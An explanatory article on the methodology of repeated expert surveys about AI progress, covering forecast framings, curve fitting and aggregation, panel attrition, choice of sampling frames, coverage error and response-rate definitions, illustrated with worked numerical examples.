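# Repeated expert surveys on AI progress: response rates, panel attrition and small recontact samples

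## What the surveys ask and how answers are compared over time

Expert surveys on AI progress ask people who work on artificial intelligence to estimate when machines will reach given abilities, from folding laundry to outperforming humans at every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level or similarly general AI, the earliest from 1972. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project on the consequences of advanced AI, and its collaborators ran the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). They put nearly the same questions to researchers again in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Because the wording hardly changed, readers could easily take a difference between two years' answers as a change in expert opinion.

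Researchers are worth asking because they know the technology and have watched it develop. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, warns that the respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, gives two more reasons for surveying researchers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. First, people had often assumed that nobody working in AI worried about catastrophe, and a survey can test that assumption even if its forecasts are poor. Second, policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of many informed people often beat the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. Journalists also use surveys as evidence of whether researchers are worried. Sandle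 (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took a new poll of AI researchers as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

### Representative and accurate

A sample is representative if its answers match those the whole group of experts would have given. Representative answers can still turn out to be wrong: even if every AI researcher answered a survey, their forecasts could be off by decades.

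The 2023 ESPAI covered 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, if it chose to. The combined forecast gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. One of the six exceptions was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which respondents gave a 50% chance of being feasible within 27 years, by about 2050.

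The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. One is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found working with Claude, the company's AI model (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the next day, the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified the proof as correct after several independent checking programs had accepted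 it.

So the event happened after three years, when the forecast had given it a 50% chance of happening within 27. This doesn't refute the forecast, because a 50% chance by 2050 allows for some chance by 2026. More cases are needed to show that experts underestimate AI progress, and there are some. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median member of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated progress, though by less than the general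 public or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions.

None of this is evidence about whether the respondents' views were representative of their colleagues'. A sample can accurately represent a profession whose members are mistaken or disagree with one another. In 2025, LEAP asked its members how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. A representative survey should reproduce that spread, which a single headline date hides.

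### The question and its two framings

The most often quoted forecast is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the ESPAI wording, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. They should also judge feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could do the work counts even if nobody buys it.

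Zhang and colleagues asked the main sample of their 2019 survey a different question, about "human-level" machine intelligence, which exists when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This appears to be a lower bar, as it leaves out up to a tenth of the tasks and has no cost condition. The ESPAI also has a related question about the full automation of labour, with "every occupation" in place of "every task", and respondents give much later dates for it.

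The surveys ask for the date in two ways. In the **fixed-years framing**, respondents give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 in the main 2019 sample). In the **fixed-probabilities framing**, they give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The ESPAI randomly assigns half its respondents to each framing, and each person keeps the same one throughout. The fixed-years framing has produced later dates in every ESPAI wave that Grace and colleagues report, though in principle the choice should make no difference. Published forecasts therefore normally pool both halves.

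### From three numbers to a curve

Either way, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts cannot just average these, since half the respondents answered for set years and the other half for set probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) also points out that "within 20 years" means 2036 to someone answering in 2016 and 2043 to someone answering in 2023. Analysts usually handle both problems by fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers, which gives a probability for every year.

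Take an invented respondent who gives the median answers of the 2023 fixed-probabilities group: a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analyst assumes that this person's beliefs follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. The shape, k, governs the form of the curve and the scale, θ, stretches it along the time axis. The probability that HLMI has arrived by year t is then

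F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du,

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the total probability equal to one. A computer searches for the k and θ that make the squared errors at the three points as small as possible:

(0.10 − F(5))² + (0.50 − F(20))² + (0.90 − F(50))².

Here the best fit has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. The fitted curve passes through 9.4% at year 5, 50.3% at year 20 and 89.5% at year 50. It is close to the respondent's answers but does not match them exactly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general pass through three points.

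Some respondents' answers fit a gamma curve poorly. Adamczewski describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance by year 150, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. He attributes this to the squared-error rule, which gives a gap of a few percentage points the same weight near certainty as near 50%, although the gap near certainty reflects a far larger difference in belief. He informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor, but the combined forecast barely changed when he refitted the data with other rules and other families of curves. Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so none can represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

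### From many curves to one forecast

The ESPAI combines its curves by the **mean of probabilities**. For each future year, the analysts average all respondents' probabilities, and these averages form the group curve. Zhang and colleagues instead used the **median of parameters**. They took the median shape and, separately, the median scale, and drew the gamma curve with those two values.

To see how the results differ, suppose three respondents have curves with a shape of 1 and scales of 10, 30 and 200 years.

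| Years from now | Three individual probabilities | Mean of probabilities | Median of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39%, 15%, 2% | 19% | 15% |
| 20 | 86%, 49%, 10% | 48% | 49% |
| 100 | 100%, 96%, 39% | 79% | 96% |

Both group curves reach 50% after 21 or 22 years, but they differ at the ends. The mean still reflects the sceptic's doubt a century out, while the median of parameters discards it and gives a steeper, more confident curve. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their real data, where the choice of method hardly changed the 50% year but did change the steepness. They had planned to use the mean but switched to the median, citing evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. Adamczewski also prefers a median, but of the probabilities themselves, and describes his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low".

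Averaging the years directly would not give a useful summary, because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. In 2023, the median answer to when HLMI would be 90% likely was 50 years, and the mean was about 457,000 years.

The choice of method matters most when comparing surveys. Grace and colleagues give 2061 as the 50% year from the 2016 data, while Zhang and colleagues, reanalysing the same data with their own method, got 2058. This three-year gap reflects no change of opinion, yet it is larger than the one-year shift that Grace and colleagues report between 2016 and 2022. Readers therefore need to check that the same method produced two published dates before drawing conclusions from the difference.

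The shaded band around a published curve is also easy to misread. In the ESPAI charts, it is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it narrows as more people reply, whether or not they agree. Individual answers vary much more widely. When Adamczewski pooled the questions on tasks and occupations, the middle half of the 2023 respondents gave probabilities of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

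### Comparing one wave with the next

Each round of a repeated survey is called a wave. In a **repeated cross-section**, such as the ESPAI, the organisers draw a new sample for every wave. Some researchers have surely answered more than one ESPAI, but the published comparisons are between groups of respondents and do not follow individuals. In a **panel**, the organisers go back to the same people, so each person's earlier and later answers form a matched pair.

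Both designs lose people through **non-response**, which occurs when invited people do not reply. It biases the result when those people would have answered differently from those who reply. Panels also lose people through **attrition**, which occurs when members drop out between one wave and a later one.

Suppose a field has ten researchers, five who expect HLMI in 2040 and five who expect it in 2080, and none of them ever changes their mind. All ten answer the first wave, and the average date is 2060. Three years later, only one of the early group and four of the late group reply. The average is now (2040 + 4 × 2080) / 5 = 2072, so experts appear to expect HLMI twelve years later than they did before.

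The organisers can detect the mistake only if they recorded who gave each answer. With a panel, they can set aside the five people who left and compare the other five's answers across the two waves. Those five averaged 2072 in both waves, so the comparison correctly shows no change. The five who left also kept their views in this example, but in a real survey the comparison would not show whether they had.

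The choice of units can also create a false shift in forecasts. Someone who answers "in 20 years" in both 2016 and 2019 has moved their predicted date from 2036 to 2039. This counts as a change of mind if the analyst compares calendar years, but not if the analyst compares waiting times.

### The main surveys

Later comparisons draw both on surveys of new samples and on surveys that return to earlier respondents. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at AI conferences in 2018. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample and a separate sample of people who had answered in 2016. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in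 2025, is a standing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes monthly tracking of its members' views and reports results from an eighth wave in April and May 2026. The expert count below comes from the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

| Survey | Who was asked | Respondents | Sample |
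|---|---|---|---|
| 2012/13 poll | Participants in two conferences, members of the Greek AI association, 100 highly cited AI authors | 170 | Fresh |
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | Fresh |
| 2018 survey | Attendees of three AI conferences | — | Fresh |
| 2019, main sample | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018 | 524, of whom 296 gave usable forecasts | Fresh |
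| 2019, recontact sample | The 352 respondents of 2016 | 84, of whom 49 could be matched | Repeated |
| ESPAI 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | Fresh |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | Fresh |
| LEAP, from 2025 | Computer scientists, industry professionals, economists, policy researchers | 277 experts in wave 2 | Repeated |

The 2024 ESPAI is missing from the table because its results were still to come when Grace described it in October 2025.

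## Choosing whom to ask: conference authors, highly cited researchers or invited experts

There is no register of AI researchers because, unlike doctors and lawyers, they don't need a licence to practise. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that they could find no ready-made list. Others have the same problem, so survey teams build their own lists from public records, usually the author names on published papers.

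The **sampling frame** is the list of people the organisers can invite, so it determines who counts as an "AI researcher" in the headline. In the poll that Sandle reported, for instance, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Professors, company engineers and doctoral students might answer that question quite differently, and if they do, the published share depends on how many of each were on the list.

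### Authors at leading venues

Most machine-learning research comes out at annual conferences, so conference programmes are a convenient source of names. The 2022 ESPAI drew on people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The organisers wrote to a random half of them, because another survey had the other half of the addresses. In 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR (another leading machine-learning conference), AAAI and IJCAI (which cover a wider range of AI topics), and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of the 3,270 people who opened that survey, 1,375 had published at neither NeurIPS nor ICML, but their forecasts were similar to those of the rest. The 2024 wave, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also went to people who had published at top venues.

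In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace defends this rule as transparent. Once the organisers have named the venues, anyone can work out who was eligible. She contrasts it with "less transparent judgments of expertise" and with surveys that spread from person to person. To recruit experts for *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), the organisers contacted about 450 AI researchers and encouraged those they emailed to forward the invitation to colleagues. When invitations are forwarded, nobody can list everyone who could have taken part, so it is hard to say whom the answers represent.

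Choosing respondents by publication venue sets a low bar for expertise, because one paper qualifies someone whether they directed the project or ran a few experiments for it as a student.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a much broader group. They collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories of arXiv, a free online repository. The articles had 165,226 different authors, and the team invited a random 99,516 of them. They preferred arXiv to a database of journal articles because researchers in companies and the public sector use it too, and 23% of their respondents worked in industry or government. The March 2026 paper describes the categories, the dates and the random draw, so Grace's description of the survey's population as "not transparent" seems harsh. The main drawback of sampling so broadly is a looser definition of an AI researcher,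 as a quarter of the respondents did not describe their job as mostly involving AI.

### People at conferences

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee picked conference attendees at random and approached them in person. They did this in the summer of 2018 at ICML and IJCAI, which ran back to back in Stockholm, and at a gathering in Prague on human-level AI (HLAI). The Prague event included the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, human-like abilities. Attendees who agreed gave an email address and received a link to the survey. The team collected 286 addresses in Stockholm and got 119 complete responses, and collected 120 in Prague and got 45.

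Surveying people at a conference reaches some whom an author list misses, such as engineers, executives and company founders. It also reaches non-experts. Seven of the 164 people who completed the survey worked in jobs like sales, human resources and journalism, and the team discarded their answers. Researchers who could not afford the trip or get a visa had no chance to take part.

The conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. HLAI attendees expected earlier dates and expressed less uncertainty. That is unsurprising, since people who think human-level AI is far off have little reason to attend a conference about it.

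The same thing happened in the 2012/13 poll. Müller and Bostrom described their AGI-conference group as committed to the view that the field should return to general AI. They defined HLMI loosely, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The AGI group's median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, while the medians for the other three groups ranged from 2048 to 2050. Because the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, the median for the whole poll was also 2040. A poll with fewer AGI enthusiasts would probably have produced a later date, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

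Asking non-experts can move the date even further. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked three groups similar questions. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2065 among authors at two AI conferences, 2061 among robotics authors and fellows of an engineering institute, and 2039 among online readers of an article about a poker-playing AI.

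### The hundred most cited researchers

Müller and Bostrom also polled researchers chosen by citation count. In May 2013 they took the 100 most cited authors in artificial intelligence, over all years, from Microsoft Academic Search, a database of papers. They replaced those who had died with the next names on the list and searched the web for work email addresses. Of the 100, 29 replied.

Such a ranking needs a database that assigns every paper to the right person, which is difficult when thousands of authors share a surname and initial. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, lets researchers claim their profile page and send corrections, which its staff verify. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) recruited from the 107,346 authors with verified profiles. This reduces mistaken identity but leaves out anyone who never claimed a page.

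The organisers also have to choose between ranking people and ranking papers. Ranking people by total citations favours researchers with long careers. Inviting everyone who wrote the most cited papers also reaches junior co-authors, but a single paper with twenty authors then adds twenty names to the list.

Total citation counts strongly favour older researchers. Suppose a researcher publishes four papers a year and each paper collects ten citations a year. After 25 years the total is 4 × 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 13,000. A newcomer who has kept up the same pace for three years has 4 × 10 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 240. Even if the newcomer's papers attracted five times as many citations, the total would be only 1,200. Müller and Bostrom's group fits this pattern. They describe its members as senior and older than the average academic, with the United States strongly represented.

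Established subfields have a similar advantage, because they produce more papers that can cite earlier work. A common remedy is to divide each paper's citation count by the average for papers of the same subfield and year. A 2015 paper with 300 citations, where the average is 30, then scores the same as a 2024 paper with 40, where the average is 4. This method still requires someone to define the boundaries between subfields.

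Citations also lag behind events. In late 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and pulled much of the field towards deep learning. Two of its three authors were doctoral students. An all-years citation ranking from May 2013 could hardly reflect that work, because other researchers had had only a few months to cite it. Highly cited researchers also showed no special foresight about neural networks. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, about 40% of all respondents chose artificial neural networks and 48% chose cognitive science, and the most cited group did not differ significantly from the others.

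A short list has one more drawback. Suppose half of the 29 people who replied expected HLMI before 2050. If they were a random draw from a very large group, the 95% margin of error on that share would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 29) ≈ 18 percentage points.

The 29 people who replied are a sizeable share of the 100 asked, so a correction for small populations applies. Multiplying by √((100 − 29) / (100 − 1)) reduces the margin to about 15 points. Without this correction, the margin for the 1,714 people who gave the 2023 HLMI forecast is 2.4 points. To get within 5 points at the same response rate, Müller and Bostrom would have needed a list of about 940 people, and most readers would not consider the 940th most cited researcher a leader of the field. All these margins assume that the people who replied resemble those who did not.

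Recent surveys have chosen prominent authors in other ways. *Expert Survey* (2025) covered research priorities in AI reliability and security. Its organisers divided the subject into 105 sub-areas, chose key papers as examples of each, and invited mainly the first authors, along with some co-authors and other specialists. This method includes small and new subfields that a ranking by citations would miss, but the result depends on the organisers' choice of papers. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part and supplied 546 assessments, about five per sub-area. LEAP's members also include "top-cited" AI scientists.

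### Do highly cited researchers forecast differently?

A list of highly cited researchers would add little to a survey if citations made no difference to people's forecasts. Grace and colleagues looked up the public records of a random sample of their 2023 respondents, divided 229 of them into four groups by number of citations, and compared the groups' HLMI forecasts. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on the forecasts.

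This is only weak evidence that eminent researchers agree with everyone else. The groups had between 53 and 63 members, so the share of people expecting HLMI by a given year would have to differ by around 19 percentage points between the most and least cited quarters for a standard test to detect it. The top quarter of conference authors is also a far larger and more ordinary group than the hundred most cited people in the world. Highly cited authors replied less often, so those who did may be unusual.

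The 2012/13 poll supports the same conclusion, though with even fewer respondents. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050 among both its most cited group and the members of the Greek AI association.

In the measurements so far, geography matters more. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. A citation list that leans towards the United States could therefore produce later forecasts than a list of the whole field, for reasons unrelated to its members' eminence.

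### The field at large or its best-informed members

Surveying the whole field makes most sense when the aim is to learn what researchers think. A few famous scientists and company heads dominate the public debate, and O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey to find out whether other researchers agreed with them. A broad sampling frame also makes a survey easier to repeat, because the organisers can apply the same selection rule to a later year's authors.

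Surveying leaders serves a different purpose. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper that introduces LEAP, targets "prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". If ministers will act on these experts' opinions anyway, it is worth recording the opinions carefully and checking them against events. Leaders may also know more. Staff at the main AI companies work with systems that outsiders have not yet seen, while an author whose only paper was about medical images, for example, may never have thought about general AI.

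Some evidence suggests that people closer to the work have made better forecasts. Todd found that AI experts in general expected slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months mostly took between six and 18 months. But Todd scored forecasts for one short period of fast progress, when anyone who always predicts fast progress would look accurate.

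O'Donovan and colleagues give two reasons for caution about insiders. Some have money or political influence at stake, and research in the sociology of technology suggests that the people closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than those one step removed, which makes a confident insider a little suspicious. They also object to treating researchers as forecasters with privileged access to the future, because a single probability hides how varied and unsure their views are. But this broader objection doesn't help in choosing whom to survey.

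Who counts as "best informed" also depends on the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people with strong machine-learning skills knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least worried least about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. If the second explanation is right, a survey that admits only people who know the arguments will select for people who were already worried. A reader's comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (existential risk) raises the same problem for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, since someone who thinks it is very far off has less motive to become a leader in AI safety.

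A milder form of the problem affects every sampling frame in this field, since people who expect little progress in AI tend not to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this as one limitation of expert surveys, which may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

AI researchers are not the obvious experts on some questions. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report on a survey of foreign-policy specialists by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, a subject they know about. They split 46% to 54% on whether the ability to build the most advanced AI would stay with a few actors or spread to dozens, which depends largely on technical questions outside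 their field.

Organisers with enough money can survey both the leaders and the wider field. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 people, 500 are highly cited. The organisers invite extra leaders to get 200 replies from leaders and 200 from everyone else, and find that 60% of the leaders and 40% of the others expect HLMI by 2045. Pooling the replies gives 50%, but weighting each group by its share of the field gives 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 40% = 41%. The organisers can publish the 41% as the opinion of the field and the 60% as the opinion of its leaders, provided they decided who counted as a leader before seeing any answers.

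### People missing from the list

**Coverage error** arises when people outside the sampling frame would have answered differently from people in it. A survey can have this error even if everyone invited replies.

| Frame | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading venues | Anyone with one recent paper there, students included | Staff who do not publish, people newer than the list |
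| Conference attendees | Engineers, executives and others who may not publish | Anyone who did not travel |
| Most cited authors | Senior people in large subfields | Nearly everyone else, newcomers above all |
| Invited experts | People the organisers consider prominent or relevant | People the organisers have not heard of |

For an average, such as the mean expected year, the size of the error is

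error = (share of people missing) × (average of those covered − average of those missing).

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They therefore could not reach about 15% of the authors they had set out to ask. If those authors expected HLMI ten years earlier than the rest, the survey's average would be about a year and a half too late, which is a small error compared with the disagreement among respondents.

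Some gaps in a sample are deliberate. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) describes a survey of authors at AAAI and a conference on human–computer interaction. The survey's organisers excluded authors from "unsupported regions" before sending any invitations. This could be a serious problem for a forecasting survey, because leaving out a large part of Asia would remove many of the people who, on the 2023 evidence, expect HLMI soonest.

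New entrants are missing because every list of authors is out of date by the time the organisers use it. The 2023 ESPAI went out in October 2023 to people who had published in 2022. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also surveyed 2022 authors, but in May 2024. Someone who entered the field after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and published a first paper in 2023 was on neither list.

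Company researchers who do not publish are harder to allow for, since nobody knows how many there are. Their views may also differ from those of published authors. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. Anthropic is only one company, and academic AI researchers may well be closer to its staff than to the public, so the gap between company researchers and published authors could be much smaller. If unpublished company staff made up 30% of the people developing AI and expected HLMI ten years sooner than published authors, the average forecast in an author survey would be three years later than the average among all developers.

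Weighting cannot fix this, because a sample with no such people in it has none of their answers to weight. The organisers have to find these people and invite them by name, as LEAP does with key technical staff at leading AI companies. Outsiders can then no longer reconstruct the list from a public record.

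## Counting replies and usable answers

The **response rate** is the share of eligible people invited to a survey who replied. It depends on whom the organisers count as invited and how much of the questionnaire a person must fill in to count as a respondent. Some respondents never reach a given question, skip it or write something unusable, so a forecast can rest on far fewer people than the number in the survey's headline.

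### Names, addresses and replies

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues had 20,066 email addresses for their list of about 21,800 authors, but messages to 1,607 addresses bounced or failed, leaving 18,459. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. The other 2,778 give the published response rate:

2,778 / 18,459 = 15.0%.

Dividing by all the names gives a response rate of 2,778 / 21,800 = 12.7%. A stricter numerator would include only the 2,650 people the survey software marked as finished. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), "finished" appears to mean that a person saw the last question, so even these 2,650 may have skipped other questions.

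| Denominator | Opened the survey (3,270) | Answered at least one question (2,778) | Finished (2,650) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working addresses (18,459) | 17.7% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| All addresses (20,066) | 16.3% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| All names (about 21,800) | 15.0% | 12.7% | 12.2% |

Organisers can reasonably leave out authors they could not contact, provided they report how many there were, but those authors still belong to the group that the survey describes. Even the 18,459 probably overstates how many people knew about the survey, since an invitation can land in a spam folder or an abandoned university account without bouncing.

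What counts as a reply matters more when comparing waves. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, "some partial", from about 4,271 researchers contacted, a rate of 17.3%. Only 536 of the 738 respondents finished the questionnaire. The response rate fell from 17.3% in 2022 to 15.0% in 2023 if any answer counts as a reply, but rose from 12.5% to 14.4% if only finished questionnaires count.

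### The standard definitions

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, publishes standard definitions so that readers can compare rates like these. Organisers first sort everyone in the sample into groups: complete questionnaires (I), partial ones (P), refusals and people who broke off early (R), eligible people they failed to contact (NC), other eligible non-respondents (O), and people whose eligibility they do not know (U). AAPOR's Response Rate 2 is then

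RR2 = (I + P) / (I + P + R + NC + O + U).

Response Rate 1 has the same denominator but counts only complete questionnaires in the numerator. Rates 3 and 4 replace U with e × U, where e is the estimated share of the unknown group who are eligible. Rates 5 and 6 leave U out. In each pair, only the even-numbered rate includes partial questionnaires in the numerator.

How organisers treat U can greatly change the response rate. Suppose they email 1,000 authors from a database of papers but want only people who work mainly on AI. Two hundred answer an opening question about their job. Of these, 150 qualify and complete the survey, and the other 50 do not qualify. The organisers don't know whether the remaining 800 are eligible. Rate 1 counts all 800 as eligible and gives 150 / 950 = 16%. For Rate 3, the organisers might assume that three-quarters of the 800 are eligible, the same share as among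 those who replied, which gives 150 / (150 + 600) = 20%. Rate 5 leaves out the 800 and gives 100%, so it makes sense only when almost everyone's eligibility is known.

A person's publications determine whether they are eligible for the ESPAI, so U is close to zero and the choice between these pairs hardly matters. An author whose email bounces is still eligible, though, and under AAPOR's definitions stays in the denominator as a non-contact. On that basis, the 2023 rate is 13.8% for a sample of addresses and 12.7% for a sample of names. The published 15% excludes bounced emails, which brings it closer to what AAPOR calls a cooperation rate, the share of people contacted who took part.

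AAPOR also expects organisers to say in advance what separates a partial questionnaire from a break-off. One rule it offers treats anyone who answered less than half of the applicable questions as a break-off, and therefore as a non-respondent. The ESPAI counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. A stricter rule could have removed only people who didn't finish the survey, and there were only 128 of them in 2023 but 202 in 2022.

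### What raises the response rate

In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested whether payment raises response rates. They put the addresses in random order, offered the first 1,003 people $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered the next 1,003 nothing. Both groups received invitations on 11 October. By 15 October the paid group's response rate was "substantially higher", and the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

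Random assignment makes this good evidence that payment increased replies. But Grace and colleagues do not give the two rates, so readers cannot calculate how many extra replies payment produced. With about 1,000 people in each group and a response rate near 15%, chance could easily produce a gap of up to three percentage points, so the actual gap was presumably larger. The pilot also lasted only four days, so some of the people who replied quickly for $50 might have replied later for nothing.

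The $50 reward was generous for a questionnaire with an estimated median time of 16 minutes, but in some countries the payment service allowed only charitable donations, so the incentive may have worked better in some regions than in others. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace mentions that the payments cost $100,000 and that sending them to 2,000 people in many countries was a chore.

Organisers with $100,000 could pay $50 each to 2,000 respondents or $100 each to 1,000. Suppose 15% of people reply for $50 and 30% for $100. The organisers would then invite about 13,300 people at the lower reward or 3,300 at the higher one. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error would be 2.2 percentage points with 2,000 replies and 3.1 points with 1,000. The smaller survey would be less precise, but 70% of those invited would not reply, compared with 85% in the larger one. That would be a good trade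 if non-respondents hold different views from respondents. Grace suggests a related experiment in which the organisers pay some people much more than $50 and measure the effect.

Reminders seem to raise response rates a lot. In 2022, Grace sent small batches of invitations with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford University's, AI Impacts' own and none. The logos made no clear difference, and every combination had a response rate of 8–9%. After several reminders, the rate rose to about 17%. She warns that this was not a careful experiment, and some late respondents might have replied without a reminder. In 2023, most invitees received four reminders in the nine days before the survey closed.

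Organisers also use advance notice and short questionnaires. The 2023 team announced the survey several days before sending invitations, invited questions and discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back. To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. Because every invitee received both, the survey cannot show how much either measure helped.

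### How the AI surveys compare with others

Response rates have fallen with each new sample of conference authors: 21% in 2016, 20% in 2019, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. This may mean AI researchers have grown tired of surveys, but the samples also changed. The 2023 list was more than four times as long as the 2022 list and covered six venues instead of two.

Grace and colleagues consider 15% typical for a large expert survey. They cite a 2003 guide for industry by Michael Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and lower rates for longer invitation lists. For lists of more than 20,000 people, he expected about 10%. The guide is twenty years older than the survey, so comparisons with other surveys of scientists and AI specialists are more useful. Grace and colleagues cite an American survey of life scientists with a response rate of 15.7% and a 2022 survey of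 computational linguists that drew 327 people from a target population of 6,323.

| Survey | Rate | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Conference attendees, 2018 | 40% | 406 people who had agreed in person and given an address |
| Most cited AI authors, 2013 | 29% | 100 authors |
| ESPAI 2016 | 21% | Authors contacted |
| 2019, main sample | 20% | 2,652 authors contacted |
| ESPAI 2022 | 17% | About 4,271 authors contacted |
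| Life scientists, 2009 | 15.7% | Scientists invited |
| ESPAI 2023 | 15% | 18,459 working addresses |
| AI reliability and security specialists, 2025 | 10% | 515 people invited |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | 5% | Whole target population of 6,323 |
| Authors in arXiv's AI categories | 4% | 99,516 authors invited |

The ESPAI's response rate compares well with those of other mass-emailed surveys, but the table does not rank surveys by quality. The 40% at the top excludes everyone who refused to be interviewed at the conference. The 5% for computational linguists is a share of the whole target population, which may include people who never heard of the survey. A low response rate leaves more room for bias, but it does not show that the answers are biased.

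### From 524 replies to 296 forecasts

The main 2019 sample shows how much a survey can lose after people reply. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors and received 524 responses. They excluded 214 people who had not answered the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities failed to rise over time, and two who had written unintelligible text where a number belonged:

524 − 214 − 12 − 2 = 296.

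The response rate was 20%, but the forecasts come from 11% of those invited. The combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence uses answers from slightly fewer people, 289.

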